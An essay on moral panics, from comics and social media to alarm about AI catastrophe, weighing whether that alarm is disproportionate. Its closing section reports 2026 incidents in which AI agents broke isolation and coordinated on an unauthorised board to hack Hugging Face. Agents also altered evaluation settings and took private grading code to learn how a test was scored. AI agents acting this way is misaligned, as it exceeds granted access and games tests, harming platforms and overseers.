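She calls the opening stage *panic creation*. A technology spreads quickly and fills much of children's time, as radio did when Americans went from owning 1.5 million sets in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. Many people assume that the technology affects everyone in the same way and that nobody can steer it. They then link it to something else that is going wrong, such as rising crime or depression.

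In the *political outsourcing* stage, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. A politician who attacks a new technology can appear to defend children against a powerful industry, and can avoid harder subjects such as inequality or cuts to health care. Orben's example is Estes Kefauver, who investigated comics in 1954 and later ran for president. It is a poor example because Kefauver had already run in 1952, after televised hearings on organised crime made him famous.

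*Wheel reinvention* happens when scientists start studying the feared technology, which brings them funding, prestige and press coverage. They have no general theory of how media affect people, so they start again with each new technology. They first ask a crude question, such as whether radio makes children anxious, and only later ask which children, which programmes and in what circumstances. Researchers were asking these finer questions about films by 1933, but those who studied later technologies went back to the crude one.

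The cycle ends with *no progress and a new panic*. Good evidence arrives too late to guide policy, because by then the technology is part of everyday life and difficult to change. The public starts to worry about a newer technology, and researchers start studying that instead.

This account does not require anyone to lie. Orben thinks many researchers hope to help vulnerable people, but she points out that they are rewarded for studying a worry whether or not they resolve it. She is a psychologist who studies digital technology, so these incentives apply to her too.

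Defenders of the technology industry have used the idea. ITIF's podcast *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020) introduces Orben's work with a complaint about "generations of fear mongers". ITIF is a think tank that takes money from technology companies. Its Center for Data Innovation has its own version, the "Tech Panic Cycle". The Genetic Literacy Project (2024) republished part of an article that applies it to AI and says, "The tech apocalypse never arrives."

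Orben's article does not support that conclusion. She writes that somebody will eventually invent a harmful technology, and she wants governments to be able to act before the evidence is complete. She says people usually stop worrying about a technology because another one has arrived, and rarely because research has shown the old one to be safe. A fear that has faded may therefore have been false, or people may have got used to the harm.

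### Wertham's campaign against comics

In the early 1950s more than 600 comic books were on the American market, and over 95 per cent of elementary school children read them regularly. According to the Library of Congress (2022), about a quarter of comics, or 20 million copies a month, were devoted to crime and horror. Many adults blamed these comics for juvenile crime, which seemed to be rising fast. The National Archives cite a 1955 Newsweek report that the national crime rate had risen by a third since 1940, largely because of teenagers.

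Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist, was the most vocal critic of comics. His book *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) used case studies of young patients to argue that crime comics corrupted children, and he repeated the argument to a Senate subcommittee that spring. Most of the other experts disagreed. Wertham counted almost any comic as a crime comic, including Superman and stories in which cartoon animals hit each other. He opposed outright censorship but wanted the government to restrict sales to younger readers.

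Even accurate case studies could not have proved his point. If 95 of every 100 children read comics, and comics have no effect on behaviour, then about 95 of every 100 delinquents will read comics too. A psychiatrist who meets mostly troubled children will therefore find that nearly all of them read comics.

Wertham's case studies were inaccurate. After his papers opened to researchers in 2010, Carol Tilley, a professor of library science at the University of Illinois, compared his notes with his book. Her 2012 article, quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*, concluded that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

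The Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!* describes some of her examples. A 15-year-old called Carlisle told Wertham that one comic had taught him about burglary. In the book, Carlisle's remarks appear to come from five boys. Wertham left out Carlisle's comment that he had also learned about robbery from films. He blamed comics for the truancy of a 13-year-old girl called Dorothy, without mentioning that she had a reading disability, belonged to a gang and had run away from home. He had never met her, because she was a colleague's patient.

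Tilley writes in Boing Boing (2013) that some of Wertham's evidence was unaltered and that he was not solely responsible for what happened to comics. Teachers, librarians, police officers and religious leaders had also joined the campaign.

Wertham's motive is less clear than his dishonesty. He had a book to sell, but he had been campaigning since 1948 and had helped to found a low-cost clinic in Harlem, which suggests that he did not care mainly about money. He resembles Becker's sincere crusader. Tilley's discovery therefore complicates the test of private conduct, because private papers can prove that someone falsified the evidence for a danger without proving that he doubted the danger.

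Some defenders of comics had commercial ties. According to Comics Forum (2013), Wertham complained that a committee's report on comics included the opinions of publishers' paid consultants and left out replies unfavourable to the industry. The Child Study Association, which thought that children could benefit from comics, had worked with publishers to improve them. The University of Minnesota Libraries, which hold the association's files, say that this work backfired when alarm about comics grew. The association had a more reasonable view of comics than Wertham did, but its links to publishers made it easier to dismiss.

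Orben credits Wertham with helping bring about restrictive legislation, but the industry imposed the main restrictions on itself. History Matters notes that many states debated bills against comics without adopting them, partly because of a 1948 Supreme Court decision. After the hearings, publishers formed a new association with a code that limited depictions of crime and horror. The association's president published Archie, a comic about wholesome teenagers, so he had little to lose from rules that ruined some competitors.

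Video games went through a similar cycle. At Senate hearings on violent games in 1993, a Nintendo executive pointed out that his company had removed the blood from Mortal Kombat, while its competitor Sega sold a version that kept it. The industry introduced age ratings the following year. Psychologists still disagree about whether violent games make players slightly more aggressive. But violent crime by young Americans fell steeply from the mid-1990s while the games became far more popular, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that they would produce a violent generation.

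### Social media, the unresolved case

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known argument against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He thinks childhood shifted from play to smartphones between about 2010 and 2015. Teenagers slept less, saw less of their friends and found it harder to concentrate. Depression and anxiety rose in several countries during the same years, especially among girls. Haidt wants schools to ban phones and governments to keep children off social media until they are 16.

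Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in Nature that March. She wrote that hundreds of researchers, including herself, had looked for effects as large as Haidt described and found small, mixed or no associations. Where depressed teenagers did use social media more, she wrote, the depression often seemed to have come first. She worried that blaming social media would distract people from other causes. Haidt replied that none of the alternative explanations could account for a decline that began in several countries at about the same time.

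They disagree partly about what counts as a large effect. The online magazine Future describes earlier research by Orben, in which technology use accounted for less than half a per cent of the variation in young people's well-being, about as much as eating potatoes. A percentage that small can still be consistent with a large increase in risk for a small group. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 teenagers use social media very heavily, and 8 of those 40 (20 per cent) are depressed, compared with 96 of the other 960 (10 per cent). Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, but because there are so few of them, heavy use accounts for only about 0.4 per cent of the variation in depression. A parent of a heavy user and a statistician could disagree about whether these figures are alarming.

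Studies published in 2025 did not settle the dispute. Jason Nagata and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten and found that those who increased their use of social media had more symptoms of depression a year later. Depression did not predict later use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression. In an experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues with about 35,000 American adults, staying off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks slightly improved their moods. This is weak evidence about children who grow up with these platforms, since a child who leaves alone may lose touch with friends who stay.

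Both sides have faced questions about their interests. Odgers began her review by predicting that Haidt's book would sell well because it told "a scary story about children's development". The book became a bestseller, and Haidt founded a campaign around it. Odgers's doubts are useful to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, but that is not evidence that Meta influenced her. In January 2026 Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues reported that about half of the social media research in leading journals came from authors with ties to the industry, and that most of these authors had not disclosed their ties.

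Meta has the most money at stake. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 allege that it ended a study in 2020 after people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed and participants' expectations had influenced the result. That objection is reasonable, but Meta could have designed a better study if it wanted to know whether leaving Facebook had these effects.

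Governments acted without waiting for agreement. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect on 10 December 2025, and the French National Assembly voted in January 2026 for a ban for children under 15. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. A verdict about one person's illness cannot establish how much of the rise in teenage depression social media caused.

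These events do not fit the end of Orben's cycle very well. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and gave parents something newer to worry about, but the strictest law on social media took effect three years later. Australia may also produce some of the evidence researchers have lacked, because they can compare teenagers there with those in similar countries.

### Out of proportion to what?

The social media dispute shows the main difficulty with the concept of a moral panic. A sociologist needs independent evidence of the size of a threat to call the alarm about it disproportionate, and researchers still disagree about the size of the threat from social media after more than a decade of data.

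Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks that careful researchers can often measure what has happened, such as the number of muggings. But people are usually also reacting to a possible threat and to the feeling that something they value is in danger, which are harder to measure. Some critics conclude that sociologists only compare the public's picture of the world with their own. Garland rejects this for disputes about facts, but thinks that differences of judgement are largely unavoidable in disputes about morals.

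Garland also points out that outsiders apply the label "moral panic", almost always to people whose fears they do not share. The historian Philip Jenkins had spent ten years exposing exaggerated menaces when he began a book to show that child pornography on the internet was another, but he found "a quite authentic problem that has been neglected". After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, several experts on moral panics declined to use the term for the American reaction, even though they thought it fitted in most respects. Garland thinks this was partly because nobody knew how great the danger was, but mainly because the experts did not want to express scepticism amid so much grief. Whether scholars call an alarm a panic therefore depends partly on their sympathies.

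Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, objects to treating panics as irrational overreactions. He sees a panic as a brief, volatile form of *moral regulation*, the wider effort by some people to control how others behave. A panic breaks out when the usual means of control appear to have failed. He argues that a claim about harm succeeds because it resonates with people's experience as parents or taxpayers, not because anyone has assessed the harm objectively. This approach lets sociologists study how an alarm spreads without first deciding whether it is justified. But anyone who adopts it can no longer use the term "moral panic" to say that an alarm is exaggerated, which is usually why people use the term.

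The sociologist Erich Goode defends the idea of disproportion in *Moral panics and disproportionality* (2008), using the alarm about LSD in the 1960s as his example. In 1966 a New Jersey official called the drug "the greatest threat facing the country today" and said it was more dangerous than the Vietnam War. The next year the journal *Science* published a weak study claiming that LSD damaged chromosomes. The news spread across the country, while a careful refutation in 1971 received much less attention.

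Goode points out that critics of the concept of moral panic contradict themselves when they say both that nobody can measure disproportion and that the reaction to LSD was proportionate. He measures it by comparing harms. Alcohol causes delusions and permanently damages unborn children, but in the 1960s it caused nothing like the outrage that LSD did. He also lists clues to a panic: atrocity stories turn out to be false, people present rare outcomes as typical, campaigners attach their own causes to the issue, and everyone uses words such as "epidemic" and "unprecedented".

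His comparison with alcohol works because doctors can count the people each drug has harmed. Nobody can do this for extinction. Suppose AI has a one in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths, which is the chance multiplied by the toll, is 8 million, and a government could justify very costly precautions. If the chance is one in a million, the figure is 8,000, which is fewer than die on American roads in three months. The surveyed researchers' estimates vary by more than enough to change the conclusion. Anyone who calls the alarm about extinction disproportionate has therefore already assumed that the probability is low, and needs a separate argument for that.

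Goode's clues are also less useful for a new technology. Calling a danger "unprecedented" is often a sign of exaggeration, but some events have no precedent. Campaigners attach their own causes to real dangers as readily as to imaginary ones.

### How the alarm about AI differs

| | Comics | Social media | Catastrophe from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Psychiatrists, teachers, clergy | Psychologists, parents, some former employees | Company heads, researchers, campaigners |
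| Who is blamed | Publishers | Platform companies | AI companies, and the systems themselves |
| The harm | Juvenile crime, already reported to be rising | Teenage depression, already rising | Extinction or loss of control, forecast |
| How long the concern has lasted | Early 1940s to mid-1950s | More than a decade so far | Since about 2005 among a few specialists, since 2023 among the wider public |

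Many of the warnings about AI come from people who make it, which is the most obvious difference from the earlier panics. No comics publisher told the Senate that comics might ruin a generation. This is why Luccioni and LaCroix call the alarm about AI an inverted panic. Manufacturers usually understand their products better than psychiatrists and clergymen do, which is a reason to take the manufacturers' warnings more seriously. But the biologists who paused their work on recombinant DNA were also experts on their own experiments, and they seem to have overestimated the danger.

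Another difference is that AI companies can answer those who blame them, using lobbyists, lawyers and campaign money, whereas the Mods and Rockers hardly could. Garland suggests that many alarms now resemble culture wars, in which groups of similar strength fight over whose way of life deserves respect, and the American dispute over AI is partly like this. But people who fear extinction are not mainly objecting to anyone's morals. Garland distinguishes moral panics from the fear of material hazards such as nuclear accidents and global warming, though he adds that people who begin by fearing a hazard often end by condemning a way of life.

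Orben's cycle fits some worries about AI much better than others. It fits the fear of extinction poorly because nobody can see that harm yet, whereas people arguing about comics and social media could see a harm and disagreed about its cause. The fear that chatbots will leave young people isolated directly succeeds the fears about radio and comics, and Luccioni and LaCroix cite research which found that early anxieties about AI companions were often exaggerated. Such findings have little bearing on whether people could lose control of a much more capable system.

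The alarm about AI has also outlasted a typical moral panic. According to Critcher, panics fade when a newer issue displaces them, when a law appears to deal with the problem, when its symptoms decline or when critics discredit the people who started the panic. None of these had ended the concern about AI by late 2026, and critics had tried to discredit the people raising it. But persistence is weak evidence that a warning is true. Garland counts the European witch-hunts of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries among moral panics, and they lasted for generations.

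### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, most of the evidence that AI systems might escape human control came from theory and artificial tests. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their ability to hack. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself over many steps. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

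OpenAI says that five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers on 19 July. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Anyone who calls the alarm about AI a panic now has to account for these events. Goode says one sign of a panic is that the frightening stories turn out to be false, but this one was true. People worried about AI had predicted for years that capable systems might break rules to reach a goal and work together in ways their makers had not intended. The agents did both, on a real company's computers. People can still exaggerate a real danger, as journalists did with methamphetamine, but sceptics can no longer say that nothing of the kind has happened.

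Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents made OpenAI's security failures sound like unpredictable quirks of a machine, when existing rules on product safety and corporate responsibility should have applied. They are right that a company should answer for what its software does, and California makes a similar demand in its lawsuit. But OpenAI's responsibility for the agents does not make them less dangerous.

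The incidents are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. The agents were apparently trying to get information about a test, not power over people, and humans discovered the break-in. To threaten humanity, AI systems would have to stay hidden or resist being shut down for much longer, obtain far more resources, and have some reason to use them against people. The break-in makes the first steps easier to imagine, but it is little evidence about the later ones, or about whether companies will improve their safeguards faster than the agents improve.

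How much the break-in should change someone's mind depends on what she expected beforehand. Suppose that in June 2026 she thought there was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. She also thought a break-in like this had a 90 per cent chance of happening if a catastrophe was coming, and a 60 per cent chance if not, because careless companies and clever software seemed likely to produce such accidents anyway. The break-in should then raise her estimate of catastrophe only to about 7 per cent. If she had put the chance of a break-in without a coming catastrophe at 10 per cent instead of 60, her estimate should rise to about 32 per cent. Sceptics who expected AI agents to cause serious security incidents can therefore reasonably remain doubtful about extinction, while those who dismissed such incidents as science fiction have more reason to reconsider.
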